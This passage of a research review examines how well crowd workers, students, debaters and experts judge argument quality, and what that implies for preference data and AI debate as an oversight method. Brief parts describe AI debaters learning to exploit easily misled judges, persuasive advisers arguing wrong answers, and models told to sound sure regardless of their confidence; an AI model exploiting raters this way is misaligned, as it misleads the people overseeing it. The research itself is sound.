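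Romberg and colleagues also found that the crowd's average score for overall quality was typically 0.43 points away from the experts' average, on a scale whose ends are only two points apart. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (Wachsmuth and Werner, 2020) found that guessing the same average score for every argument would miss the experts' score by 0.45 points. By this measure, the crowd was hardly more accurate than a constant. But unlike a constant, the crowd's scores tended to rise and fall with the experts' scores. This matters more for preference data than the gap does, because a comparison of two answers records only which one is better.

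Alpha for the specific dimensions of quality depends on how the crowd ratings are combined, so the table doesn't really show that lay raters can judge tone and plausibility but not whether premises support a conclusion. When Wachsmuth and colleagues combined the ratings with MACE, the model that estimates each worker's competence, alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.38 for cogency and fell from 0.54 to 0.26 for appropriateness. Only overall quality stayed at 0.43 under both methods.

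When the ten raters per argument were split into two groups, the first five reached an alpha of 0.38 with the experts on cogency and the other five reached 0.05. A study with only five raters per argument could therefore have reported either number. Wachsmuth and colleagues concluded that five raters are too few but ten might be enough, since the first group's results resembled those of all ten. Ten are probably too few as well. Romberg and colleagues found an alpha of 0.10 for individual crowd workers on cogency. At that level, the average of five ratings has a reliability of about 0.36, and the average of ten about 0.52.

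### The students who agreed best

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues repeated the exercise with 108 undergraduates who had no experience in the field, using the reworded criteria. Each student was supposed to score ten arguments, but some didn't finish and some scored the wrong set, which left 248 arguments with at least three ratings. Across all criteria, alpha was 0.37 among the students and 0.40 among the experts, but on most individual criteria the students agreed with each other slightly more than the experts did.

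For 163 of the 248 arguments, the researchers had more than three student ratings and kept the three that agreed best. Under this rule, a group can look reliable even if its members are guessing. If three people score an argument at random from 1 to 3, all three give the same score 11% of the time. If five people do so, at least three give the same score 63% of the time, and the researchers would keep those three. Real students don't guess at random, so the selection raised their agreement by less than this. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues mention the selection as a possible reason for the students' high agreement.

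When Romberg and colleagues recalculated alpha from the full set of student ratings, the students' figure for overall quality fell from 0.41 to 0.23.

| Alpha between individual raters | Cogency | Effectiveness | Reasonableness | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Students, best-agreeing three | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Students, all ratings | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
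| Crowd workers, all ratings | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

When Mirzakhmedova and colleagues combined the students' and experts' ratings, alpha dropped to 0.25. That figure seems to cover three students and three experts per argument. If so, it overstates how closely the students agreed with the experts, because only nine of the fifteen possible pairs of raters consist of a student and an expert. Three of the others are pairs of experts and three are pairs of students. For the average to be 0.25, the nine mixed pairs must have had an alpha of only about 0.16.

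The crowd's average scores for overall quality were more closely related to the experts' than the students' were. Romberg and colleagues found almost no relation between the students' averages and the experts', although individual students agreed with one another more than crowd workers did. Having fewer ratings per argument would weaken the relation but shouldn't eliminate it. The rewording may have changed what the students were judging, or the mix-up over which arguments to score may have left errors in the data. Either way, agreement within a group was a poor predictor of its agreement with experts.

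### Who counts as an expert?

The three experts in these comparisons were researchers in computational argumentation who had helped write the taxonomy. They also judged quite differently from one another. Wachsmuth and Werner compared each expert's scores with the majority score of all three. On overall quality, two experts differed from it by an average of 0.26 and 0.27 points, and the third by 0.14. On global relevance, the average differences were 0.40, 0.41 and 0.22. All these figures are on the low side because each expert's own vote helped decide the majority.

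Length may have influenced the experts too. Wachsmuth and Werner trained a simple statistical model only on counts of characters, words, sentences and similar units. It predicted the experts' average score for overall quality about as well as a model that also used information on content, style, evidence and spelling. A longer argument often contains more reasoning, so the experts may have been right to prefer it, but Wachsmuth and Werner think the result casts doubt on the validity of the scores.

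*Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) used a different kind of expert, people with advanced degrees in linguistics. Romberg and colleagues calculated an alpha of only 0.25 for these experts' ratings of overall quality. They surveyed 103 datasets of argument quality and found that researchers had selected annotators for expertise in 16 and for consistency with experts in 18. Selecting for consistency may well produce better labels, but the resulting dataset can't show how close ordinary lay raters come to experts.

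Competitive debaters could also serve as experts. *ArgAnalysis35K* (Joshi, Pitre and Haribhakta, 2023) contains 34,890 pairs of a short argument and an "analysis" that defends it, rated by about 200 people with debating experience. Three raters per pair said whether they would recommend the argument to a friend for a speech, and whether they would recommend the analysis. Having taken part in one debate at school or college was enough to qualify, so some raters were probably closer to educated lay people than to specialists.

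Joshi and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.89 and compare it with 0.83 from Gretz and colleagues. The comparison is mistaken because the 0.83 measures agreement on which side an argument supports. Gretz and colleagues' figure for agreement on quality was 0.12.

The 0.89 is also hard to reconcile with another result from the same project. Joshi and colleagues had a different set of annotators rate 500 of the pairs again. The rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.69 to 0.74 for arguments and 0.59 to 0.62 for analyses, depending on how they combined the ratings. If individual debaters agreed on quality at 0.89, the scores of two panels of three should have correlated at about 0.96. The highest correlations instead imply agreement between individuals of roughly 0.49 for arguments and 0.35 for analyses. These figures are close to the argumentation researchers' 0.44 and well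 above any agreement the crowd reached, though the texts were different and many came from experienced debaters.

Debaters may agree because they have learned the same conventions, and an argument can win a debate without being sound. One of the pairs with the top score supports a ban on changing one's racial appearance. The analysis is that anti-discrimination law depends on race being unchangeable, so allowing people to change it would undermine the law. But anti-discrimination laws commonly protect religion too, which people can change.

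A subject specialist would be better placed to catch factual errors. One of the 304 debate-portal texts argues against plastic water bottles, claiming that they contain "only filtered tap water" and that big companies make a 1,000% profit. Two of the three argumentation experts gave its premises the top score for acceptability. Someone who knew the industry would have pointed out that much bottled water comes from springs and wells. Specialists have a weakness too, since they often have a position in the dispute they are judging. None of the comparisons between lay raters and experts described here used specialists in the topics of the arguments.

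### A dataset of philosophical critiques

The 2017 crowd workers were offered ten cents to read an argument and score it on fifteen criteria. At the US federal minimum wage, that pays for about 50 seconds of work. The debaters of *ArgAnalysis35K* spent a little over a minute on each pair. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) typically spent 5 to 15 minutes on a short item in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*.

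Cooper and colleagues study what they call conceptual questions, such as whether utilitarianism is true or what makes a voting system fair. Nobody has access to the right answers or an accepted method for finding them, but people can make progress by arguing. Cooper and colleagues think that arguments on such questions are easier to evaluate than conclusions, especially if a rater can see what an argument is responding to. Two philosophers who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that a particular objection to it is serious, or that it misses the point.

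Each item in the dataset pairs a position with a critique of it. The dataset has 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, on topics including ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1.

| Score | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
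| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a reader who makes an effort can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the criticism |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one objection |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Centrality times strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. Suppose the position is that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and that either would establish Z, making Z 75% likely. A critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about a third, because without X the probability of Z falls from 75% to 50%. If the critique refutes X completely, its strength is 1 and the product is also about a third. If it only halves confidence in X, the product is about a sixth.

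One item shows why this work takes time. The position claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise contains an "ought". This objection is plausible but wrong, because the premise only reports what somebody believes, which is a matter of fact. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique objects to the second premise, because saying that all of Dahlia's beliefs are true implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1. Both critiques open with the same sentence and blame a hidden "ought" in a premise, so a rater who skimmed them could easily have missed the difference.

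### What discussion could and couldn't settle

Cooper rated almost every critique in the dataset, while the other five raters covered between 25 and 211 each. To test how much the ratings depended on the rater, the group compared ratings of 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all 52, and two others rated 43 and 23. They first rated the critiques without seeing each other's scores, then discussed their disagreements for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and for some time in writing. They were told to change a score only if the arguments gave them a reason to, not just because they were outnumbered.

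Cooper and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of ratings as a weighted average of the gaps between scores, with half the weight on the overall score, so two raters who differ by 0.1 on every score are about 0.1 apart. The raters' average distances from the group's eventual average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards.

These numbers can't be compared directly with the alphas from the debate portal, even though they look much better. The distances aren't corrected for chance, and many critiques in the dataset are plainly weak, so two raters can be close on most items by giving them low scores. Each rater's final scores also count towards the final average, which brings those scores a little closer to it.

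Many of the large initial disagreements arose because raters had understood a position or critique differently, or had different views on how fully a critique must spell out its point. Large gaps in correctness ratings often came from a rater misjudging by eye what share of the statements were true, and these gaps were usually easy to resolve. In other cases, raters disagreed about whether a line of argument worked. They could also agree closely on a critique's strength while holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was true, as Cooper and colleagues' theory predicts.

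Some difficulties came from the texts themselves. A vague critique may point towards a good objection without quite making it, so raters have to decide how much credit to give for an argument they partly supplied themselves. Cooper and colleagues noticed this particularly with critiques by language models, which sometimes made a correct point and then continued in a way that suggested they hadn't understood it. Raters also had to decide how much background to assume. For example, one position was that selecting an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The objection in the critique was that an act is wrong only if it harms some particular person, and the selected child would otherwise not have existed. Many people find this principle intuitive, but philosophers have raised serious objections to it, and the critique looks weaker to a rater who takes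 these objections into account.

Three large disagreements remained after the discussions. In one case, raters still found each other's reading of the text implausible. Another concerned the claim that a lack of money, like a lack of ability, doesn't make a person less free, because only interference by other people can do that. The critique was that it would be odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Four raters gave it overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, because they disagreed about how compelling the comparison was. In the last case, the position was that the state should relocate households to even out the ethnic mix of districts, and the critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. The scores ran from 0.13 to 0.70, because the raters disagreed about whether anyone who proposes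 forced relocation must already have considered that objection.

These results show how closely a small group of experts can agree if they put in enough effort, but no lay raters took part, so the two groups can't be compared. Four of the six raters co-wrote the paper, and they had written some of the critiques themselves. After an early period, the software hid the source of each critique, but raters could often guess whether a language model had written it. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. For instance, a group with less in common might have found that fewer of its disagreements were misunderstandings.

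### No single answer, or too little time?

One explanation for low agreement among experts, held by Romberg and colleagues, is that judgments of argument quality are unavoidably subjective and several assessments of the same argument can be valid. As evidence, they point out that even the experts who developed the taxonomy agreed only moderately when applying it. They want datasets to keep every rater's label, and models to learn the spread of opinion instead of one averaged score. They also object to removing raters who differ from their peers, since this treats a minority view as an error.

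The other explanation is that raters work too fast and know too little about the context of each argument. Either explanation would lead us to expect low agreement, so we can't use low agreement to tell which is right. Romberg and colleagues say they did not try to separate mistakes from legitimate differences.

Raters agreed about as much on effectiveness, which depends on the audience, as on cogency, which is about whether the premises support the conclusion. Among the debate-portal experts, alpha was 0.31 for effectiveness and 0.37 for cogency, and among crowd workers it was 0.11 and 0.10. If differences in taste were the main problem, agreement on effectiveness should be much lower. Taste may still affect cogency ratings, because people differ in how much support they think a conclusion needs, but many of the disagreements are probably plain mistakes.

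Better instructions may have helped the same experts. In a pilot round, seven of the taxonomy's developers scored 20 comments using short definitions, and alpha was at most 0.22 on every criterion. After they discussed the results and rewrote the guidelines, three of them reached an alpha of 0.44 on overall quality. However, the later group was smaller and scored different texts, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new guidelines alone.

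The best evidence for the second explanation comes from Cooper and colleagues' test. Before the meetings, and before seeing anyone else's scores, Cooper rechecked most of her 52 ratings. Her average distance from the group's eventual average fell from 0.123 to 0.077, most of the way to the distance the raters reached after hours of discussion. She could consult language models' ratings while rechecking, but thought they helped much less than the second look. Social pressure can't explain this change, nor can a difference in values, which should have survived a second reading. The evidence covers only one person and 52 critiques, and she later took part in the discussion that produced the final average.

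Both explanations are probably right about different arguments. There may be no single answer to whether the comparison with the missing legs is convincing, and it would be wrong to outvote the person who gave it 0.35. But there is a right answer to whether "Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry" is a statement of fact, and a rater who gets it wrong mostly needs a few more minutes to think. Cooper and colleagues' raters could settle most of their large disagreements, which suggests that disagreements with a right answer are more common, at least among people with similar training.

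Developers paying for preference data need many raters where opinions truly differ, and should record how the votes split. If raters are merely hurried, fewer people with more time would do better, because ten quick votes may only repeat the same first impression. Lay raters didn't get ten minutes per argument in any of these studies, so we don't know how much of their distance from the experts is due to haste.

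## Do lay raters prefer the argument for the right answer?

Lay raters prefer the argument for the right answer only slightly more often than chance. In the most direct test, crowd workers chose it 62% of the time and people trained in logic chose it 74% of the time. Raters within each group agreed with each other more often than their accuracy alone would explain, so they probably shared some standard besides correctness. Psychology studies report much better judgment, but mostly on puzzles whose solution a reader can check in a few seconds.

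### Questions with an answer key

Experts disagree with one another about open questions, so their judgments are an awkward standard for assessing raters. If a question has a known answer, researchers can assess raters without experts. They collect arguments for different answers, have raters choose the better argument, and count how often its conclusion is true. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, hope that people can eventually judge arguments on questions without known answers. They recommend first testing judges on questions where the researcher knows the answer and the judge doesn't, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the judge was right.

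A true conclusion doesn't guarantee a good argument, though. People sometimes reach the right answer by a lucky guess or by two mistakes that cancel out, and a careful argument can reach the wrong answer because of one arithmetic error. A rater who prefers the careful argument is judging the reasoning well, but the test counts this as an error. The test can also overstate raters' skill, because someone who solves the problem first and then picks whichever argument reaches the same answer will score well without evaluating any reasoning. Both problems are smaller when the question contains everything needed to answer it and the rater can't easily solve it alone.

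### Seventeen problems

Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, got their arguments from 18 teams of 5 to 21 volunteers. The teams had 48 hours to solve a set of problems and had to write a rationale for each answer. The final collection has 279 rationales on 17 problems, averaging 162 words each.

The researchers then showed 218 crowd workers a problem and two rationales for it, and asked which team had justified its answer better. Workers weren't told which answers were right. They made 1,915 comparisons, each repeated by three workers. Six experts did the same for nine of the problems, with two experts judging each pair of rationales. All six had postgraduate training in logic or the psychology of reasoning and had experience grading logic coursework.

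When two answers differed in accuracy, crowd workers chose the rationale for the more accurate one 62.2% of the time, and experts 74.4%. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because the experts saw only nine of the problems and the crowd did better on those nine than it did overall. In a separate analysis of those nine, the crowd was right 66% of the time and the experts 76%.

| Problem type | Crowd workers | Experts (first problem only) |
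|---|---|---|
| Completing a visual pattern | 98% | 93% |
| Critiquing an argument (two problems) | 87%, 36% | 96% |
| Syllogisms | 77% | 92% |
| Drawing conclusions from data | 74% | 86% |
| Finding the source of a document | 74% | not tested |
| Working out where and when a photo was taken (three problems) | 60%, 68%, 74% | 65% |
| Reading comprehension (two problems) | 69%, 52% | 87% |
| Identifying an object | 65% | 90% |
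| Logical principles | 60% | 72% |
| Probability (two problems) | 52%, 55% | 44% |
| Predicting a move in a real game of checkers | 52% | not tested |
| Estimating the number of candies in a jar | 51% | not tested |

The results at the bottom of the table are weak evidence about the raters, because a well-reasoned candy estimate can be further off than a wild guess, and a checkers player may make a bad move.

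The most extreme figures depend on very few rationales. Of the 16 answers to the visual puzzle, 94% were correct, so the 98% seems to come from a single wrong rationale that lost to nearly all the others. The second critique problem had 13 rationales and 86% of answers were correct, so about two were wrong, yet the crowd preferred these to the correct ones nearly two-thirds of the time. This shows that one or two plausible wrong arguments can mislead most of a crowd, but it is too little evidence to conclude that lay raters are bad at this kind of problem.

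The first probability problem is more troubling, because the experts did badly too. In group A, 20 of 100 people have a flying licence, and in group B, 60 of 100 do. The task is to find the probability that a person drawn at random from all 200, who turns out to have no licence, belongs to group A. One team pointed out that 80 people in A and 40 in B have no licence, so the chance is 80 out of 120, or 67%. Another team set out Bayes' theorem in symbols and arrived at 25%, because it used the shares of people who do have a licence. Readers had to spot that error within otherwise sound algebra. Across all the rationales for this problem, crowd workers preferred the more accurate answer 52% of the time and experts 44%. Marcoci and colleagues suggest that the experts struggled partly because only 7% of the teams' answers were correct.

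Raters also worked fast. The median comparison took the crowd about nine seconds and the experts 14, although raters had usually read the rationales already in earlier pairs.

### More agreement than accuracy

Two crowd workers agreed on 70.6% of pairs, and two experts on 81.0%. Marcoci and colleagues give 50% as the chance level, so these figures must measure agreement between two raters. If they measured the share of three raters who sided with the majority, they could never fall below two-thirds. The corresponding kappas are about 0.41 for crowd workers and 0.62 for experts. The crowd's kappa is almost the same as the IBM team's 0.42, and Marcoci and colleagues obtained it without removing raters who disagreed with the rest.

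This looks like good news until one compares it with accuracy. Suppose two raters are each right 62.2% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.622² + 0.378² = 0.387 + 0.143 = 0.53

They should therefore agree on about 53% of pairs, not 71%. For two experts who are each right 74.4% of the time, the same calculation gives 62%, not 81%.

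Some of the excess agreement could arise because problems differ in difficulty, since nearly all raters are right on easy problems and therefore agree. But calculating expected agreement separately for each of the 17 problems and averaging the results raises it only to about 59%. Differences in difficulty between individual pairs can't explain the rest either, unless most raters prefer the wrong argument on some pairs. Without such pairs, agreement would be highest if raters were certain of the right answer on some pairs and guessed on the others. To be right 62.2% of the time, they would have to be certain on 24.4% of pairs, and they would then agree on 62.2% of all pairs.

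The accuracy figures exclude pairs with equally accurate answers (ties), while the agreement figures apparently include them, so agreement on the remaining pairs could be lower than 71%. If half of all pairs were ties, raters would have to agree on 88% of the ties for agreement on the other pairs to be as low as 53%. Because neither answer in a tie is more accurate, such high agreement on ties would have to come from a shared standard other than correctness.

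That standard may be a good one, because two rationales for the same answer can differ in clarity or completeness. Raters who notice this are doing what the researchers asked. But a shared preference for longer rationales or a certain style would produce agreement just as easily.

The difference matters for anyone who hopes to fix lay ratings by collecting more of them. If p is the chance that one rater is right, and errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

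p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.241 + 0.439 = 0.68

Seven such raters would reach 75%, about as good as one expert, and 25 would reach 90%. Suppose instead that raters share their mistakes. On 69% of pairs, 82% of raters prefer the right argument, and on the other 31%, 82% prefer the wrong one. With these invented figures, one rater would be right 62% of the time and two would agree 70% of the time, both close to what Marcoci and colleagues found.

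| Raters voting | Majority correct, independent errors | Majority correct, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | 68% | 66% |
| 7 | 75% | 68% |
| 25 | 90% | 69% |

If raters share the same errors, adding more of them can't raise accuracy above 69%, because the extra votes only strengthen the wrong majority in the other 31% of cases. Irving and Askell argue more generally that majority votes can strengthen weakly good judgments and make weakly bad ones worse.

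### What the preferred rationales had in common

Marcoci and colleagues looked for linguistic features associated with a rationale being chosen. They took the 148 rationales on the nine problems that both groups had judged and used software to score each one on 121 such features. They then fitted a LASSO regression, which discards features that add little to the prediction.

Only two features remained in the model of the crowd's choices. One measures comparison and precedent, and rises with words such as "than", "average" and "last". The other measures elaboration, and rises with phrases such as "in addition". The model of the experts' choices retained eight features. On new rationales for familiar problems, the correlation between the models' predictions and the raters' actual choices was above 0.5.

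The models did much worse on problems left out of the training data, where their predictions could hardly match a simple word count at identifying accurate answers. Marcoci and colleagues conclude that more work is needed before such a model can be applied across different kinds of problem. A modern reward model uses far more information than 121 word scores, so it may not fail in the same way. But the result suggests that a model can predict raters' choices well on familiar material without having learned much about correctness.

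The crowd's combined votes were only a slightly better guide to accuracy than word count. A rationale's word count had a correlation of 0.27 with accuracy, while the share of comparisons the rationale won had a correlation of 0.34 when the crowd judged and 0.41 when the experts did.

Raters had a stronger preference for the work of large teams. Crowd workers chose a rationale from a team of 21 over one from a team of five 82% of the time, and experts did so 85% of the time. Marcoci and colleagues had expected larger teams to reason better, and regard this result as evidence that the method is valid. The evidence is weaker than it looks because there were only four teams of each size, so the result may reflect the particular people in them.

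### Why psychologists are more optimistic

Cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have a theory that implies lay people should be good at recognizing the argument for the right answer. They argue that human reasoning developed mainly for arguing with others, rather than for thinking alone. In their view, people are lazy and biased when they produce reasons for their own views, but much stricter when they evaluate someone else's. In a review of this argumentative theory, Mercier calls the difference a "fundamental asymmetry between production and evaluation". In a 2018 interview with Prosocial World, Mercier and Sperber cite as evidence the success of small groups in solving problems, where whoever has the best solution tends to convince the others.

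A group might also follow its most confident member. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tried to separate the effect of arguments from that of confidence. They had 42 students in Paris solve three short puzzles. One asked for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Each student then read an earlier participant's argument, printed with no tone of voice or other sign of confidence, and could change their answer.

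For a larger online experiment, they used a different puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say that it's impossible to tell, because nobody knows whether Linda is married.

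| What participants read | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball and similar puzzles, one opposing argument | 18 of 40 | 0 of 35 |
| Marriage puzzle, one opposing argument | 65 of 166 | 0 of 19 |
| Marriage puzzle, arguments for both answers | 21 of 50 | 0 of 5 |
| Marriage puzzle, one randomly chosen opposing argument | 41 of 83 | 0 of 20 |

Nobody in the table switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The wording of the good argument did not explain its success either. The researchers changed the puzzle to ask whether a married person was looking at another married person, so that the same argument no longer worked. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly was then persuaded by it. People who were more confident in their answers were not clearly more or less likely to change their minds.

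Face-to-face discussion had a larger effect. Among Swiss students, 22% solved the marriage puzzle alone and 63% after discussing it in groups. In all 11 groups that included someone with the right answer, the others accepted it, even when that person wasn't the most confident. The analysis excluded one further group, which had objected that "married" and "not married" don't cover every case. Among ten-year-olds solving two arithmetic puzzles, 14 of the 15 groups that included someone with the right answer adopted it.

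These results seem to contradict those of Marcoci and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Trouche and colleagues show that good arguments change more minds than bad ones, not that most people prefer the good argument. More than half of those who started with the wrong answer kept it after reading a correct argument. When participants read both arguments, which is closest to what a rater does, only 26 of 55 (47%) ended up with the right answer. That figure isn't directly comparable with the crowd's 62%, because participants had already committed to an answer and many were swayed by a strong intuition, but it is still far from the perfect record in the right-hand column.

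Trouche and colleagues also chose their puzzles to give arguments the best chance of working. They relied on a condition that the psychologists Laughlin and Ellis set out in 1986: people who can't solve a problem must know enough to recognize a correct solution. Anyone can check the answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle by adding $1.05 and 5 cents.

Results are weaker when the right answer is harder to argue for. The children also had a puzzle about a collector who buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The profit is €20, but many people say €10, because buying the stamp back for more than its last selling price feels like a loss. Only eight of 13 groups with a correct member adopted the right answer, and confident children often persuaded the others of the wrong one. Trouche and colleagues suspect that children who had done the sums correctly couldn't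 explain why the other answer was wrong. They also cite earlier work in which arguments for the standard answer to base-rate problems were no more convincing than arguments against it. These problems require people to combine background frequencies with new evidence, as in the flying-licence question that Marcoci and colleagues' experts got wrong.

### Judges who read both sides

Irving and Askell discuss debate, a proposed AI training method that depends on people recognizing the better argument. Two AI systems argue for different answers, a person picks the winner, and the systems learn to say whatever wins. If the judge is good enough, honest arguments should win, and the judge may reach answers they couldn't have found alone. If the judge is too easily misled, the systems will learn to exploit this. Irving and Askell suspect that a threshold of judging ability separates the two outcomes,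 and say that only experiments with people can show which side we are on.

Khan and colleagues (2024) had AI systems debate questions about a text that the debaters could read but the judge couldn't. Making the debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite effect for a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half of the time. Judges deferred more to a more persuasive adviser and so made more mistakes.

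Recchia and colleagues then tested a more ordinary situation, in which 192 people questioned a language model they knew was usually right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading these arguments didn't help overall, but it did help when the model was wrong.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between two AI systems, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a conversation with one. In the conversations, judges switched in 75% of sessions when the AI correctly opposed their wrong answer, and in 51% when it wrongly opposed their right answer. In Trouche and colleagues' puzzle experiments, wrong arguments overturned none of the right answers. An AI system that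 cites sources over three rounds is harder to resist than one printed sentence, and some of the judges' right answers were probably guesses. But the judges also had no quick way to check a medical claim for themselves.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on little-known facts about science and technology, such as US policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s. Among 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The improvement is real, but it began below chance, and with so few judges the final figure isn't clearly above 50%. Talking to a single adviser made 80 people much more confident but didn't improve their accuracy.

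Carro and colleagues also formed artificial panels of three people who had read the same debate. The panels' majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. In one of the experiments that supplied these votes, participants then discussed the debate for three to ten minutes before giving a final answer. Their accuracy stayed at about 62%, while their confidence rose. In the marriage puzzle, one person who understood the problem could show the others why they were wrong, but these judges had all read the same arguments and none of them could demonstrate the answer.

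### From puzzles to open questions

The size of the gap between good and bad arguments seems to depend on whether a reader can check the step that matters. Some arguments on open questions have such a step, such as the critique that mistook a statement about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs for a moral claim. A lay rater who saw that mistake explained would probably recognize it, as people did with the marriage puzzle. This is a reason to show raters an objection alongside each argument, particularly if they would otherwise see only a single persuasive answer.

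The success of group discussion carries over less well to preference data, which usually comes from people who work alone and never hear why another rater disagreed. Exchanging reasons seems to be essential. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that the right answer to a counterintuitive puzzle spread through large groups when people could argue about it, but spread little or not at all when they could only see one another's answers. A majority vote over separate ratings is closer to the second case.

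A developer can't assume that raters will be right about arguments on the death penalty 62% of the time, as Marcoci and colleagues' raters were on their problems. Those raters could try to solve each problem themselves and compare their answer with the two rationales. A rater who does the same on a contested moral question is comparing the arguments with their own opinion.

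## How do fluency, confidence and length sway raters?

When raters can't easily check an argument, they tend to judge it partly by its style. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that crowd workers reported fewer factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, although the assertive answers contained at least as many. People comparing two chatbot answers also tend to choose the longer one. There is much less evidence that people believe a claim just because it is easy to read.

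These habits may partly explain why Marcoci and colleagues' raters agreed with one another more often than they were right. Good arguments are often easier to read, more confident and longer than bad ones, so the habits aren't foolish. But they mislead people when a writer, such as a language model, can produce the style without the knowledge that usually comes with it.

### Easy reading

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. The theory is that when a claim is easy to read for some irrelevant reason, people don't realize this and take the ease as a sign that the claim is true. Reber and Schwarz tested this in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999). They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, each saying that a city was in a particular country. Some were in red or blue, which stood out against the white screen, and others were in green,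 yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Students judged statements true more often when the colour was easy to read.

Making statements easier to read had a small effect on how true people rated them. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, found an effect of 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 0.49 for statements that people had seen before. With a difference of 0.13, the easier statement would get the higher truth rating about 54% of the time, where 50% means no effect. The effect may not be robust, because in the two online experiments of *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments*, people read high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to believe them.

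Wording can also make a text fluent, which is closer to what happens when people read arguments. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a literature review, cites an experiment in which people judged aphorisms more accurate when they rhymed. But an aphorism contains no reasoning to evaluate, so even this experiment provides little evidence about how fluency affects judgments of arguments.

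Fluency is informative if true claims tend to be easier to process than false ones, perhaps because people have seen them before. Unkelbach argues in *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007) that people learn this connection from experience. After he trained participants on statements where fluency was associated with falsehood, they judged fluent statements less true. This suggests that feedback could also teach raters to stop relying on fluency. Without such training, fluency probably has the strongest effect on lay raters judging unfamiliar topics, since it tends to influence people most when they know little and have no better evidence.

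### Confidence

People who know more about something are usually more confident about it, so it often makes sense to defer to a confident speaker. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, tested it on 28 pairs of students who had to identify a suspect from nine photographs. One student in each pair had a police-style composite picture that closely resembled one of the faces, and the other had a composite that resembled none of them. They could talk for two minutes but couldn't see each other's composite. Each earned 40p if both chose the right face, 20p if both chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they disagreed.

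The students with the better composite were more confident, and their choice prevailed in 61% of trials, compared with 32% for their partners. In a second experiment, students matched simple shapes by size, and the better-informed partner prevailed 86% of the time. A third experiment found similar effects face to face and by instant message. The heuristic therefore doesn't depend on tone of voice or facial expression, and could work in written arguments too.

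These experiments varied how good each student's evidence was, not how confident they sounded. In the first experiment, some students described their composite in detail, down to the ears and eyebrows, which may have convinced their partner.

Pulford and colleagues explain that the heuristic works if both people benefit from the right answer and speakers are only as confident as their evidence warrants. It should matter most when the evidence is hard to put into words. A customer would be unwise to believe a car dealer who confidently promises that a used car will last five more years, because their interests differ. A language model's confidence may not reflect its evidence, since a developer can instruct it to sound sure of anything. Raters also need the heuristic less when they judge a written argument, because the reasons are on the page.

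*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer to an exam or trivia question was right. In one experiment with 179 participants, the researchers instructed the models to say they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of their internal confidence. Participants' estimates closely followed the wording.

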